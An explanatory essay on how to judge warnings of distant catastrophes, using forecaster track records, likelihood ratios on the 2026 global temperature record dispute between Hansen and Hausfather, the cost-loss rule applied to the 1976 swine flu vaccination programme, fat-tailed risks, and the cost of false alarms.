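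A bad record can be useful too. If events that a forecaster calls 50% likely happen only 5% of the time, readers can mark down the forecaster's next estimate of the same kind. They should still look at new evidence the forecaster offers, because a poor judge of probabilities may be the first to notice a real danger. Many people who warn of catastrophes have no scored record at all. That doesn't make them alarmist, but their estimates need support from something other than their reputation, such as a base rate or a well-tested model.

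In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. Superforecasters earned their title on short-range questions, and the experts were no more accurate than they were on the questions scored so far. A journalist who credited the 1% to "the world's most accurate forecasters", or the 6% to "the people who know most about it", would therefore imply more reliability than the evidence supports. A fair journalist would give both figures and say that neither group has a record on events of this kind.

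## Testing a projection before its date

Nobody can check a projection for 2100 against the outcome yet, but most projections also imply something testable about the next few years, the past, or a process that scientists can measure now. The more the rival views' predictions differ on one of these tests, the more the test can show.

### A result that both views expect tests neither

Suppose a geologist warns that a volcano will probably erupt within thirty years because magma is rising beneath it, and a colleague disagrees. If the geologist is right, there is an 80% chance that the ground will swell this year. If the colleague is right, the chance is 10%. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, here 8, and the rule for using it is:

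odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio

Someone who started with even odds should move to 8 to 1 if the ground swells, which is an 89% chance that the geologist who thought swelling likely is right. If it doesn't swell, the ratio is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and the chance falls to 18%. But if both geologists gave a 90% chance of small earthquakes this year, the ratio for earthquakes is 1, so earthquakes would favour neither geologist, even if they frightened the whole town.

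Faster global warming is a weak test for this reason. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, discusses a study that detected an acceleration after removing the estimated effects of volcanoes, the sun and El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that temporarily raises global temperatures. Ordinary climate models also projected some acceleration. On average, their warming rate rises from 0.18°C a decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30°C in 2013–2025, though individual simulations vary so much that the ranges for the two periods overlap. Anyone who thinks those models underestimate warming needs to point to an observation that the models rarely produce.

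### The dispute over 2026

James Hansen, whose 1988 projections are the best-known early test of climate models, thinks the IPCC underestimates global warming. He and three colleagues put climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, at 4°C to 5°C, while the IPCC's best estimate is 3°C. They also think air pollution used to offset more of the warming than the IPCC assumes, and that cleaner air has therefore sped up warming.

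In June 2026, Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues repeated an April prediction that 2026 would break the heat record set in 2024. In *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year*, they offered it as a public test against Zeke Hausfather, who had just put the chance of a record at 26.6%. They expected their forecast to look better than his by December.

Hansen's group claimed more than 99% certainty that climate sensitivity is above 3°C, but gave no probability for the record itself. The 99% can't be read as confidence in the record, because someone could be sure of high sensitivity and still worry that El Niño would fade early, a possibility the group mentioned. The two sides also disagree less over the 99% claim than it seems, since Hausfather gives his own central estimate as about 3.5°C in The Climate Brink's *Why Hansen may end up being right about 2026* (2026).

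Early forecasts for 2026 barely differed. The Met Office's *2026 outlook* (2025) gave a central estimate of 1.46°C above pre-industrial levels, just below the 1.55°C of 2024. The Climate Brink's *Zeke's 2026 and 2027 global temperature forecasts* put Hansen's own estimate at about 1.47°C, on a slightly different baseline. Then forecasters began to expect an extremely strong El Niño. Hausfather's odds of a record rose from 19% in April, as he recalled in the July edition of *State of the climate* (Hausfather, 2026), to 32% at the end of July and 67% by the November edition (Hausfather, 2026).

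November was then 2.05°C hotter than the late nineteenth century, the first month above 2°C in the European dataset ERA5. *The first month above 2C* (Hausfather, 2026) reported on 2 December that 2026 was so far tied with 2024 in that dataset, both at around 1.6°C. A month earlier, ERA5 had been the least likely of the six main datasets to show a record, with a chance under 20%, so the chance of a record in the average of the six now looks higher than 67%. Hansen's prediction was about NASA's dataset, GISTEMP, where a record was already likely in early November, so he will probably be right.

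### How much a record would prove

Hansen's group gave no probability for the record, so the table assumes 90% for 2026 and 99% for 2027. The calculation starts from even odds between Hansen's account of global warming and Hausfather's.

| Result | Chance if Hansen is right (assumed) | Hausfather's odds | Likelihood ratio | Updated chance that Hansen is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 record, average of six datasets | 90% | 26.6% (June) | 3.4 | 77% |
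| 2026 record, NASA's dataset | 90% | 65% (July) | 1.4 | 58% |
| 2027 record, average of six datasets | 99% | 96% (November) | 1.03 | 51% |

The first row looks more impressive than it should because it compares a prediction about one dataset with odds for another. In NASA's data, Hausfather's method also made a record more likely than not. Hausfather explains that the datasets largely agree about how hot 2026 would be but disagree about how hot 2024 was, so 2026 would have to be hotter to set a record in some than in others. The second row uses the same dataset for both, and there the record raises an undecided reader's estimate only from 50% to 58%. A reader who at first gave Hansen a 20% chance would move to about 26%.

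The assumption that Hansen's group was 90% sure of a record makes little difference if the record comes. In the first row, the final chance that Hansen is right would be 72% if the group had been 70% sure, and 79% if it had been 99% sure. The assumption matters much more if there is no record, because the chance that Hansen is right would then fall from 50% to 12% if the group had been 90% sure, and to about 1% if it had been 99% sure. Since a forecaster's confidence matters so much when the forecast fails, there is good reason to ask beforehand for a number that states how sure the forecaster is.

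Even 58% may be too high, because the odds in July didn't yet reflect how strong El Niño would become. When Hausfather reran his forecast using only the information available each month, he found that about 84% of the rise in his odds between March and July came from stronger El Niño forecasts. The temperatures measured in those months added only about four percentage points. Climate sensitivity doesn't determine how strong El Niño will be in a given year, so the part of the record that comes from El Niño is very weak evidence of who is right.

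In February, Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues (2026) had described a better test in *Another El Nino Already?*, where they wrote that even a moderately strong El Niño might bring a record in 2026, mainly because of high climate sensitivity. Hausfather's method put the chance of a record at only about 7%, using the El Niño forecasts from March. If Hansen's group had put it at just 50%, a record would have been evidence for their view, because they would have rated it about seven times as likely as he did. But the El Niño that arrived looks like the strongest ever measured, so nobody will find out whether a moderate one would have brought a record.

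In July, *Beware Media Hype. It's Not the El Nino!* (Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues, 2026) argued in advance against blaming El Niño for a record in 2026. Because 2024 was the peak year of its El Niño and 2026 is only the lead-in year, the paper argued, a record in 2026 would be extra evidence of high sensitivity. The point about timing is fair, but Hausfather's forecast already allowed for the timing and still gave a 65% chance of a record in NASA's data. Announcing beforehand that a result will support a theory is more honest than doing so afterwards, but it doesn't make the result any less likely if the rival view is right.

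The margins are also small compared with natural swings in temperature. According to Borenstein (2026), in *"Crazy" November record heat was so far above normal*, an El Niño usually adds about 0.2°C to global temperatures, and this one may add twice that. Hausfather's July forecast for NASA's dataset was about 0.02°C above the 2024 record. Differences between long-term trends also build slowly. The world has warmed at 0.28°C a decade over the past 30 years, and one of Hausfather's estimates of the current rate is 0.34°C. After ten years, the difference in warming would be 0.06°C, less than a third of what an ordinary El Niño adds. The years after this El Niño will be more informative, because an unusually fast trend should keep temperatures high once the Pacific has cooled.

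An indicator can stop distinguishing between two explanations before the result arrives. In December 2025, Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues projected 1.7°C for 2027 in *Global Temperature in 2025, 2026, 2027* and wrote that this would further confirm the acceleration. Hausfather expected 1.57°C at the time, so the result could have favored one forecast over the other. By August 2026 he also expected 1.70°C, having changed little except the El Niño forecast. Hansen deserves credit for forecasting 1.7°C first, but that temperature in 2027 would no longer show whose explanation is better.

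### Choosing a fair opponent

A theory can look stronger than it is when compared with a bad forecast. Borenstein (2026) reported for the Associated Press in August that about a month earlier NOAA had given 2026 only a 0.1% chance of being the hottest year. Dividing the assumed 90% by 0.1% gives a ratio of 900, which would show only that NOAA's forecast was poor, even though it would seem to prove Hansen's theory almost beyond doubt.

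Berkeley Earth's *July 2026 Temperature Update* (2026) raised its estimate of the chance of a record from 12% to 69% in one month. Hausfather thinks his own odds for that dataset were much higher than 12% largely because he included El Niño forecasts for the rest of the year. A useful comparison tests the warning against the strongest version of the opposing view and uses the same information for both on everything the two sides don't dispute.

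### Checking one link at a time

A long-range warning usually depends on a chain of causes, some of which may be measurable decades before the predicted outcome. Part of Hansen's argument concerns rules that cut the sulphur in ship fuel from 2020. This left fewer particles in the air to reflect sunlight and brighten clouds, so the Earth absorbed more heat. Hansen's group estimates that the change has added at least a few tenths of a watt per square metre, while Hausfather and Piers Forster calculated 0.079 watts. If "a few tenths" means 0.3, Hansen's figure is almost four times theirs. Scientists can narrow that gap by studying clouds over shipping routes, without waiting for 2100. Hausfather mentions a new preprint whose estimate may fall between the two.

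The Earth's energy imbalance is another link. It rose from around 0.5 watts per square metre in the 2000s to around 1.25 over the past decade, and Hansen's group puts it at 1.58 for the 15 months to March 2026. Both sides accept this rise, so it doesn't decide between them. They disagree about the cause. Hansen's group argues that the Earth now reflects so much less sunlight that melting ice and cleaner air can't account for the change. The group concludes that clouds must be shrinking or thinning as the planet warms, which would imply a sensitivity of at least 4°C. The satellite comparison by Gyuleva and colleagues gives this view some support.

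Confirming one step in a warning's argument doesn't confirm the whole argument. If a warning depends on five independent steps and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Proving one step raises this only to 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Disproving one reduces it to zero, though the catastrophe might still happen in some other way. So the most useful step to check is often the one that both the warner and the critics consider weakest.

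### Running a model on the past

Reproducing past years is a serious test of a model only if modellers didn't use those years to adjust it. Global warming since 1970 is a poor test of climate sensitivity because nobody measured how much air pollution cooled the planet, so modellers can choose a value that makes the result fit. Hansen's group gives three combinations of climate sensitivity and pollution cooling that all match the observed warming.

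| Assumed increase in cooling from pollution, 1970–2005 | Climate sensitivity needed to match the warming |
|---|---|
| None | About 3°C |
| 0.5 watts per square metre | 4.5°C |
| 1 watt per square metre | 6°C |

The model reproduces the past half-century whichever row a modeller chooses. Hansen's group thinks the middle row fits best over the whole period since 1880, but it puts more weight on the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, when there was no modern air pollution. Newer evidence, including gases trapped in ancient groundwater, suggests that the world was then 6°C or 7°C colder than in the present warm period, rather than about 4°C, as scientists long assumed. A larger difference implies a more sensitive climate, and Hansen's group estimates a sensitivity of 4°C to 5°C from this comparison. The test is more independent than the recent record, but it relies on indirect measurements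 of ancient temperatures, and a planet coming out of an ice age may not respond exactly as a warm one does.

Old models provide a cleaner test. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler checked when 45 models from about seven years ago projected the first month above 2°C. The midpoint was 2034, and more than 20 of the models projected a date after 2035. The first such month was November 2026.

That is some evidence that the models warm too slowly, though weaker evidence than the eight-year gap suggests. The first month above a threshold is by definition an extreme, and a record El Niño brought it forward. November was 0.59°C above Hausfather's long-term trend, compared with 0.45°C for the hottest month of the 2016 El Niño. With a spike the size of 2016's, November would have been around 1.9°C, and the models would have passed this test for at least a little longer. ERA5 was also only 0.05°C above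 2°C, and the datasets have recently differed by as much as 0.1°C, so some of the others may not show a month above 2°C. An average over several years would be a fairer test.

### Probabilities that have to fit together

Some mistakes are visible without any new data. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a devastating pandemic by 2035 and an 8% chance by 2045, at least one number must be wrong, because every pandemic that begins by 2035 also begins by 2045. For the same reason, human extinction can't be more likely than a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. A forecaster's overall probability of disaster must also lie between the probability if a policy is adopted and the probability if it isn't.

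A forecaster's revisions should fit together as well. Someone who says 10% today but fully expects to say 20% next year, whatever happens in between, should say 20% now. Large revisions are not a fault in themselves. Hausfather's odds of a record rose from 19% in April to 67% in November, which might look like a sign that he didn't know what he was doing. If his forecasts are well calibrated, a record follows about 67% of the time once they reach 67%. Let *q* be the chance, as of April, that they would ever get that high. Then:

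0.67 × *q* ≤ 0.19, so *q* ≤ 0.28

A good forecaster could see a rise like this up to 28% of the time. NOAA's 0.1% is much harder to defend. By the same formula, a good forecaster's 0.1% has at most a 0.2% chance of ever reaching 50%, but by early November Hausfather thought a record in NOAA's dataset was too close to call.

Passing these checks proves little, because a person who gives every disaster a 0% chance over every period is consistent. The checks can expose carelessly chosen numbers, but when two numbers conflict, they can't identify which is wrong.

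### Rewarding people for predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters before the outcome is known, according to how closely they predict the median forecast of another skilled group. The groups can't talk to each other, and the second group knows it will be paid the same way. If everyone expects the others to work hard and look at the evidence, the best strategy is usually to do the same and report an honest estimate.

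*Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), by Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock, tested paying forecasters for how well they predict other forecasters' answers. One experiment compared this with ordinary scoring, using questions whose answers would soon be known. People paid for predicting others were about as accurate as people paid for predicting the outcome. In another experiment, separate groups of superforecasters estimated how various policies would affect the number of deaths from COVID-19. Nobody can observe these effects directly, because only one set of policies is carried out.

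The first experiment is good evidence that the method makes people try. But neither the experiment nor a good short-range record can show that their answers about 2100 will be accurate.

The larger weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it rewards agreement with another group rather than accuracy, so it is better for finding out what careful people think than for testing whether they are right. Suppose a virologist has private evidence that puts the risk of a pandemic at 20%, but expects the other group to say 5%. If the penalty is the squared gap between the two forecasts, she expects a penalty of 0.0225 for saying 20% and none for saying 5%. She therefore scores best by withholding the evidence that a warning system should bring out. The choice of group also matters. In the 2022 tournament, a person trying to match the superforecasters would have given a much lower chance of extinction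 than one trying to match the experts.

### Saying in advance what would change your mind

People who warn of a distant catastrophe can make their claim easier to test by naming an indicator, a date, a source of data, a probability and what they will do if they are wrong. For example, someone who believes that climate sensitivity is high might write (the numbers are made up): "I am 90% sure that sensitivity is above 4°C. There is an 80% chance that 2028 to 2030 will average more than 1.65°C in NASA's dataset. If they don't, I will lower my 90% to 60%."

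That promise also fixes what the believer may conclude from success. Today's estimate has to equal the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is:

0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%

A hot three-year period would justify raising the estimate to 97.5% at most. Anyone who says no result could lower their confidence can't consistently claim that some result would raise it.

Hansen's group named the year and explained its reasoning months before the outcome, and invited people to compare the result with a rival's. But it left out the probability of a record and didn't specify how far a cooler year would reduce its 99%. Hausfather gave probabilities and published his method, though he joked that "second warmest, with a one-in-three chance of a record" is hard to lose spectacularly. One result can hardly refute such a forecast, but a long series of such forecasts can be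 scored. In a public bet, like the one Paul Ehrlich and Julian Simon made about metal prices, both sides have to settle the terms beforehand. People who warn about AI can similarly name what they expect systems to do by a certain year.

A group can have good reasons for changing a predicted date. In December 2025, Hansen's group projected a record global temperature for 2027. By April 2026 it expected a record in 2026 as well, and it published its reasons. It is a bad sign when a group predicts collapse by 2020, then by 2030, then by 2040, and never explains what it got wrong the first time. Other bad signs are a predicted outcome that gets vaguer as the date approaches, a switch to whichever dataset fits the prediction, and an excuse that would cover any failure, such as a hidden cause that nobody can measure.

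People who dismiss warnings protect their claims from evidence in the same ways. If a commentator attributes every hot year to El Niño and treats every cooler one as proof that global warming has stopped, no temperature could count against their view. They should have to say how hot the years after an El Niño would need to be to change their mind.

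## Deciding what response a small probability justifies

Critics who call a warning alarmist may mean that the stated probability is too high or that the proposed response is out of proportion. Either complaint can be right without the other. A scientist may be right that a new virus has a 3% chance of causing a pandemic but wrong that schools should close now. An activist may exaggerate that chance tenfold, to 30%, and still ask for a precaution worth taking at 3%.

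A disaster doesn't have to be nearly certain to justify action, and some people probably exaggerate because they assume it does. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, nobody knows exactly how dangerous 3°C or 4°C of global warming would be, but that uncertainty is a reason to cut emissions and build sturdier infrastructure, much as people insure houses that probably won't burn down.

### The cost-loss rule

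Suppose a town can salt its roads for $1,000 before a cold night. If the roads freeze without salt, accidents will cost $10,000, and salt would prevent all of them. Salting is then worth the money, on average, whenever the chance of ice is above 10%. In general, acting pays when:

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*

Here *p* is the probability of the danger, *C* is the cost of acting, and *L* is the loss that acting would prevent. *L* is often much smaller than the total loss. If salt prevented only half the accidents, *L* would be $5,000 and the break-even probability would be 20%.

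A town that follows this rule will often salt roads that don't freeze. On nights when the chance of ice is just over 10%, almost nine warnings in ten will be false alarms, even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated and the town makes the right decision every time.

The rule treats a $10,000 loss as exactly ten times as bad as a $1,000 loss, which isn't true for someone the larger loss would bankrupt. It also compares acting now with never acting, and leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence.

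### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a respiratory infection, and one of them died. The cause was a new flu virus that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests indicated that it had spread to more than 200 recruits (Sencer and Millar, 2006, *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*). David Sencer, then the director of the CDC, recommended vaccinating the whole population. In March, President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to do it, but no pandemic followed.

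Hansen and Tickner, who count the programme among the four needless measures in their list of 88 cases, report that the flu pandemic of 1957 cost the United States about $7 billion and the one in 1968 about $3.9 billion. If the new virus had threatened a repeat of 1957 and vaccination would have prevented all the losses, the break-even probability was:

135 / 7,000 ≈ 1.9%

If vaccination would have prevented only half the losses, it was 3.9%. These figures leave out the harm the vaccine did. Doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, among people who had received the vaccine, and the government stopped the programme in December. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed. They probably cost the government about $100 million, on top of the roughly $124 million that federal, state and local agencies had spent on the programme.

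| Cost of the programme | Like 1957, all losses prevented | Like 1957, half prevented | Like 1968, all losses prevented | Like 1968, half prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $135 million (the budget) | 1.9% | 3.9% | 3.5% | 6.9% |
| $224 million (with lawsuits) | 3.2% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 11.5% |

The second row still makes the programme look better than it should, because the programme vaccinated only about 40 million of the 200 million people it was meant for. Vaccinating everyone would have caused more injuries and lawsuits. But prices roughly doubled between 1957 and 1976, so if the $7 billion is in 1957 dollars, the break-even figures for a pandemic like that one should be about half as high.

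Counting deaths instead of dollars makes vaccination look much better. The syndrome struck about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, and six of the first 107 reported patients died. At those rates, vaccinating 200 million people would have killed roughly 60 to 110 of them. The 1957 pandemic killed about 70,000 Americans. A vaccine that halved such a toll would, on average, have saved more people than it killed if the probability of a pandemic that deadly was above about 0.3%.

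### What the advisers thought the odds were

*Sencer Decides*, a chapter of Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg's 1978 study of the programme, describes the meeting on 10 March at which the CDC's scientific advisers discussed the virus. Most of them seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they didn't debate these figures because they regarded them as personal judgement, not science. This was a serious omission, because the programme passes every test in the table at 20% but only the most generous one at 2%.

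Sencer's memo to the government said there was a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu, which could easily suggest higher odds than most of his advisers would have given. It also noted near the top that the related virus of 1918 had killed 450,000 Americans, although none of the advisers expected a literal repeat, since doctors now had antibiotics. Sencer and Millar remember the CDC deliberately playing down 1918, but the memo's wording supports Neustadt and Fineberg's account. The warning was therefore somewhat alarmist, but the response was still defensible given the advisers' own odds.

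### The stockpile that nobody costed

One adviser, Russell Alexander, wanted to make the vaccine but store it until the virus showed signs of spreading. He also asked what evidence should make the government switch between vaccinating and stockpiling, but nobody answered him.

Stockpiling would have saved less money than it might seem, because most of the budget was for making the vaccine. GAO's *Answers to Questions Regarding Swine Flu Program* (1977) lists $100 million for vaccine, $26 million for grants to the states and $9 million for administration and other expenses. The main saving would have been the injuries and lawsuits. Suppose that immediate vaccination would have prevented half the losses of a pandemic like 1957 and a stockpile only a quarter (both fractions are made up). The difference is $1.75 billion. If immediate vaccination cost only the extra $26 million, it was the better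 choice at any probability above:

26 / 1,750 ≈ 1.5%

Adding $100 million in legal costs raises the figure to 7.2%. Nobody could have known about the lawsuits in March, though Alexander had warned against putting foreign material into 200 million people without a clear need.

The comparison depends mostly on how fast people could have used the stockpile. The CDC argued that the vaccine took two weeks to work, while infected travellers could spread the virus around the country by plane in days. *Field Trials*, a later chapter of the 1978 study, reports that the CDC expected most vaccination programmes to take two or three months. The polio researcher Albert Sabin thought trained volunteers could vaccinate everybody in an area within a day or two, and one state's health commissioner said he could have covered his state in six weeks. In its staff study, the CDC never considered organising emergency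 workers such as army reservists, or even opening clinics on Sundays.

The case for waiting also grew stronger with time. By late June, the southern hemisphere's flu season was approaching its peak and no swine flu had appeared there. The government now had better evidence than in March but had no agreed rule for using it. Britain vaccinated high-risk groups and kept a small stockpile, while New York City took the federal money and put off aggressive action until there were signs of a pandemic.

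In 2006, Sencer and Millar still thought that "it is better to err on the side of overreaction than underreaction" when lives are at stake, but they accepted that the decision to start vaccinating because of the outbreak at Fort Dix deserved serious debate.

### When the worst outcomes dominate the sum

The swine flu calculation uses a single size of disaster, but most dangers could cause anything from minor to severe damage. Suppose there is a 94% chance that climate change will cost 2% of the world's income, a 5% chance that it will cost 20%, and a 1% chance that it will cost 90% (the numbers are made up). The average loss is 3.8%, and half of it comes from the two unlikely outcomes, which someone who plans only for the most likely outcome would ignore.

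How much the worst outcomes add to the expected loss depends on how quickly the probability falls as the damage rises. If a disaster becomes a quarter as likely each time its size doubles, each doubling adds half as much to the expected loss as the last, and the total levels off. If the probability only halves, each doubling adds the same amount and the total grows without limit. Economists say a distribution has a fat tail when probability falls unusually slowly as outcomes become more extreme. Steinhardt's list of past catastrophes is close to the second case, since events that killed ten times as many people were about a tenth as common. The expected number of deaths is still finite, because a disaster can't kill more people than are alive.

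Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that fat tails can dominate decisions about the climate. He assumed that people have too little experience of extreme warming to rule it out, so their uncertainty gives the distribution a fat tail. He also assumed that each further loss hurts people more as they get poorer, without limit as their consumption approaches zero. Under these assumptions the expected harm is infinite, a result he called the "dismal theorem". He avoided infinity by putting a finite value on the survival of civilisation, but the answer then depends heavily on that value. In one of his examples, society would give up about 83% of its consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ended all life.

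Weitzman also estimated that doubling carbon dioxide had a 5% chance of eventually causing more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of causing more than 20°C. He got these figures, which he called "wildly uncertain", by averaging the upper limits of 22 studies of climate sensitivity and allowing for greenhouse gases escaping from thawing soils. Both probabilities now look much too high, since even Hansen's group puts climate sensitivity at only 4°C to 5°C.

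In a draft paper, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), Nordhaus, another leading climate economist, criticised both Weitzman's theory and his numbers. Weitzman's second assumption implies that people would pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid however improbable the impact was, even at odds of one in 10²⁰, but real societies tolerate tiny risks of extinction when preventing them would be ruinously expensive.

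Averaging the upper limits of studies is also a mistake, because a study with hardly any data can raise the average as much as a very precise one. One of the 22 studies Weitzman averaged set no upper limit, so using its published result would have made the average infinite. He used 8.2°C as its limit instead. Nordhaus argued that Weitzman should have combined the evidence from all the studies before estimating an upper limit.

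The theorem also requires the tail to be very fat, or people to be extremely averse to risk. Nordhaus looked at how often output per person had collapsed in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found that the tail was not fat enough at normal levels of risk aversion. This is only moderately reassuring, because a ruined country can get food and loans from its neighbours, and that help wouldn't be available if the whole planet were ruined.

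Nordhaus suggested testing whether the tail of rare, extreme events matters, rather than ignoring it, by repeating a calculation with rarer and rarer events included. An engineer might plan first for an earthquake that has a 1% chance each year, then for one with a 0.1% chance, then 0.01%. If the best building code stops changing, the remaining tail hardly matters. If it keeps changing, the answer is unreliable because it depends on where the engineer stopped. The test also has to include what a policy can achieve. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, their damage, however great, doesn't help anyone choose between policies.

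Weitzman seems right that treating small, uncertain probabilities as zero is arbitrary. But his theorem doesn't justify unlimited spending, and he said himself that its relevance has to be decided case by case.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, the figure holds only if the report's reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for mistakes. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

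P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times the report's estimate of one in a billion.

One in a thousand is not a pessimistic rate for serious errors. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Experts also make mistakes when lives are at stake. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. It reached 15 megatons because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

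Their main example is particle colliders, which some people feared might create a black hole or a strange form of matter that would consume the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, but no physicist can be that sure of having made no mistake.

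An earlier safety study, for a collider at Brookhaven in New York State, put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion a year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of an error at each step would add up to a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found that the study had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for observation selection, the fact that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. But their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion a year.

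A flaw in a safety argument doesn't make a disaster likely. The overall risk also depends on the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. If that chance were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the overall risk would stay at about one in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what number to use. Their formula is a good reason to distrust extremely low estimates, but it can't be used to calculate a better one without further evidence. Several independent arguments for safety help more, because they would all have to fail. The safety report for the Large Hadron Collider used three to argue against a disaster caused by black holes.

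The formula also reduces extremely high estimates. Suppose somebody is 99.9% sure of a disaster, but there is a 5% chance that their reasoning is wrong, in which case the risk would be 10%. The overall probability is then about 95%. Mid-range estimates change much less, so the possibility of flawed reasoning matters most when a warning or reassurance is stated with near-certainty.

### Can a big enough threat justify anything?

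If tiny probabilities count, an invented danger could seem to outweigh every real one. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger threatens to kill a trillion people by magic unless you give him your wallet. You are almost sure he is lying. But if you think there is even a one in a billion chance that he is telling the truth, the expected loss from refusing is a thousand lives, which outweighs the loss of your wallet.

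Ord and colleagues answer a similar objection with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world, but there is no known way that it could. *Not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. A warning passes this test only if there is some reason to think one choice is more dangerous than the other.

The stranger can also make his threat a thousand times bigger just by saying so. If each such increase makes his story at least a thousand times less believable, the expected loss doesn't grow. Discounting his claims this way is a sensible habit, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, because nobody has proved that belief should fall that fast.

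*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how to assess public risks, considers the same objection to warnings about AI and replies that the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". That is a good answer to the mugging comparison, but we still need to check whether the claimed probabilities are supported. Under the cost-loss rule, it also matters how much of the loss a particular policy would prevent. A 5% chance of disaster is a strong reason to pass a law that would halve it, but doesn't justify a law that would leave it unchanged.

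### What false alarms cost in trust

False alarms may also make people ignore the next warning. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested this with 354 people, who decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads. Some received advice from a computer program that recommended salting whenever the chance of freezing passed a threshold.

In one experiment, people were less likely to follow a program's advice when it gave nine more false alarms, for a total of 38 in 56 recommendations, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. The effect was moderate. Warnings worked best when they included a probability. The experiment is good evidence that false alarms can reduce trust, but it is much easier to ignore a program in a laboratory than a siren at home.

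The evidence from real warnings is mixed on whether false alarms make people ignore later ones. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes how some residents of Carnation, a small city in Washington State below a dam with a warning siren, stopped evacuating after false alarms. But when the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed people in the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996, they found that earlier false alarms had little influence on whether people left.

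The swine flu programme set off "an enduring public backlash against flu vaccination", according to Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak*. It is hard to say how much of the backlash came from the false alarm, because people had also heard about the nerve disease and seen vaccine makers refuse to release the vaccine until the government agreed to cover claims against them. Sencer and Millar think this refusal led the public to believe that something was wrong with the vaccine.

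The cost-loss calculation should include the trust lost through false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people live below a dam, 80% of them would obey a warning today, and a false alarm would reduce that to 75% for the next warning. If the next warning has a 5% chance of being real, a false alarm today would lead to 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 more deaths on average. A warning today with a 10% chance of being real would save 0.10 × 800 = 80 lives on average, so the operators should clearly give it. At 0.3%, it would save only 2.4, and they might do better to keep quiet or to tell people the odds without ordering them to leave.

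### Pressure to stay quiet

Caviola and colleagues asked people to imagine they had foreseen a deadly storm. For some, the storm had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and for others a 99% chance of killing one million. The expected number of deaths was almost the same, but those who imagined the unlikely storm feared more blame for warning of it. They were also more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously.

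Their fear seems realistic. In another of the ten studies, judges and lawyers rated a warning as less justified if the danger never arrived, even though the person who gave it had the same evidence either way. People who warned of an unlikely danger received less blame if they had said it was unlikely. Stating a probability therefore protects the person giving the warning as well as informing those who hear it.

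Scientists may understate danger for professional reasons too. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, call this "erring on the side of least drama" and cite predictions about Arctic ozone and the possible collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. Their examples show that it can happen, but a few chosen cases can't show that it usually does. Alexis Berg of Harvard, a reviewer for Science Feedback, disputed a newspaper article that accused climate scientists of badly underestimating climate change, and noted that scientists' projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s. The old temperature projections that Hausfather and colleagues checked were too high about as often as too low, which doesn't suggest a general bias towards restraint.

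Companies have a simpler reason to play down a danger. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that some firms recruited respected scientists they could call on if anyone linked their products to a hazard.

### Pressure to exaggerate

A headline about millions of deaths attracts more readers than one about a 2% risk, and a charity may raise more money by describing the worst case. It is easier to show that such rewards exist than to show how much they distort warnings. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading flu expert who advised on the 1976 programme, thought a pandemic very likely, but he also saw swine flu as a splendid opportunity to show the country the value of preventive medicine. Another adviser hoped to "strike a blow for epidemiology", which he thought received too little recognition. These hopes could have affected either man's judgement even if he was honest.

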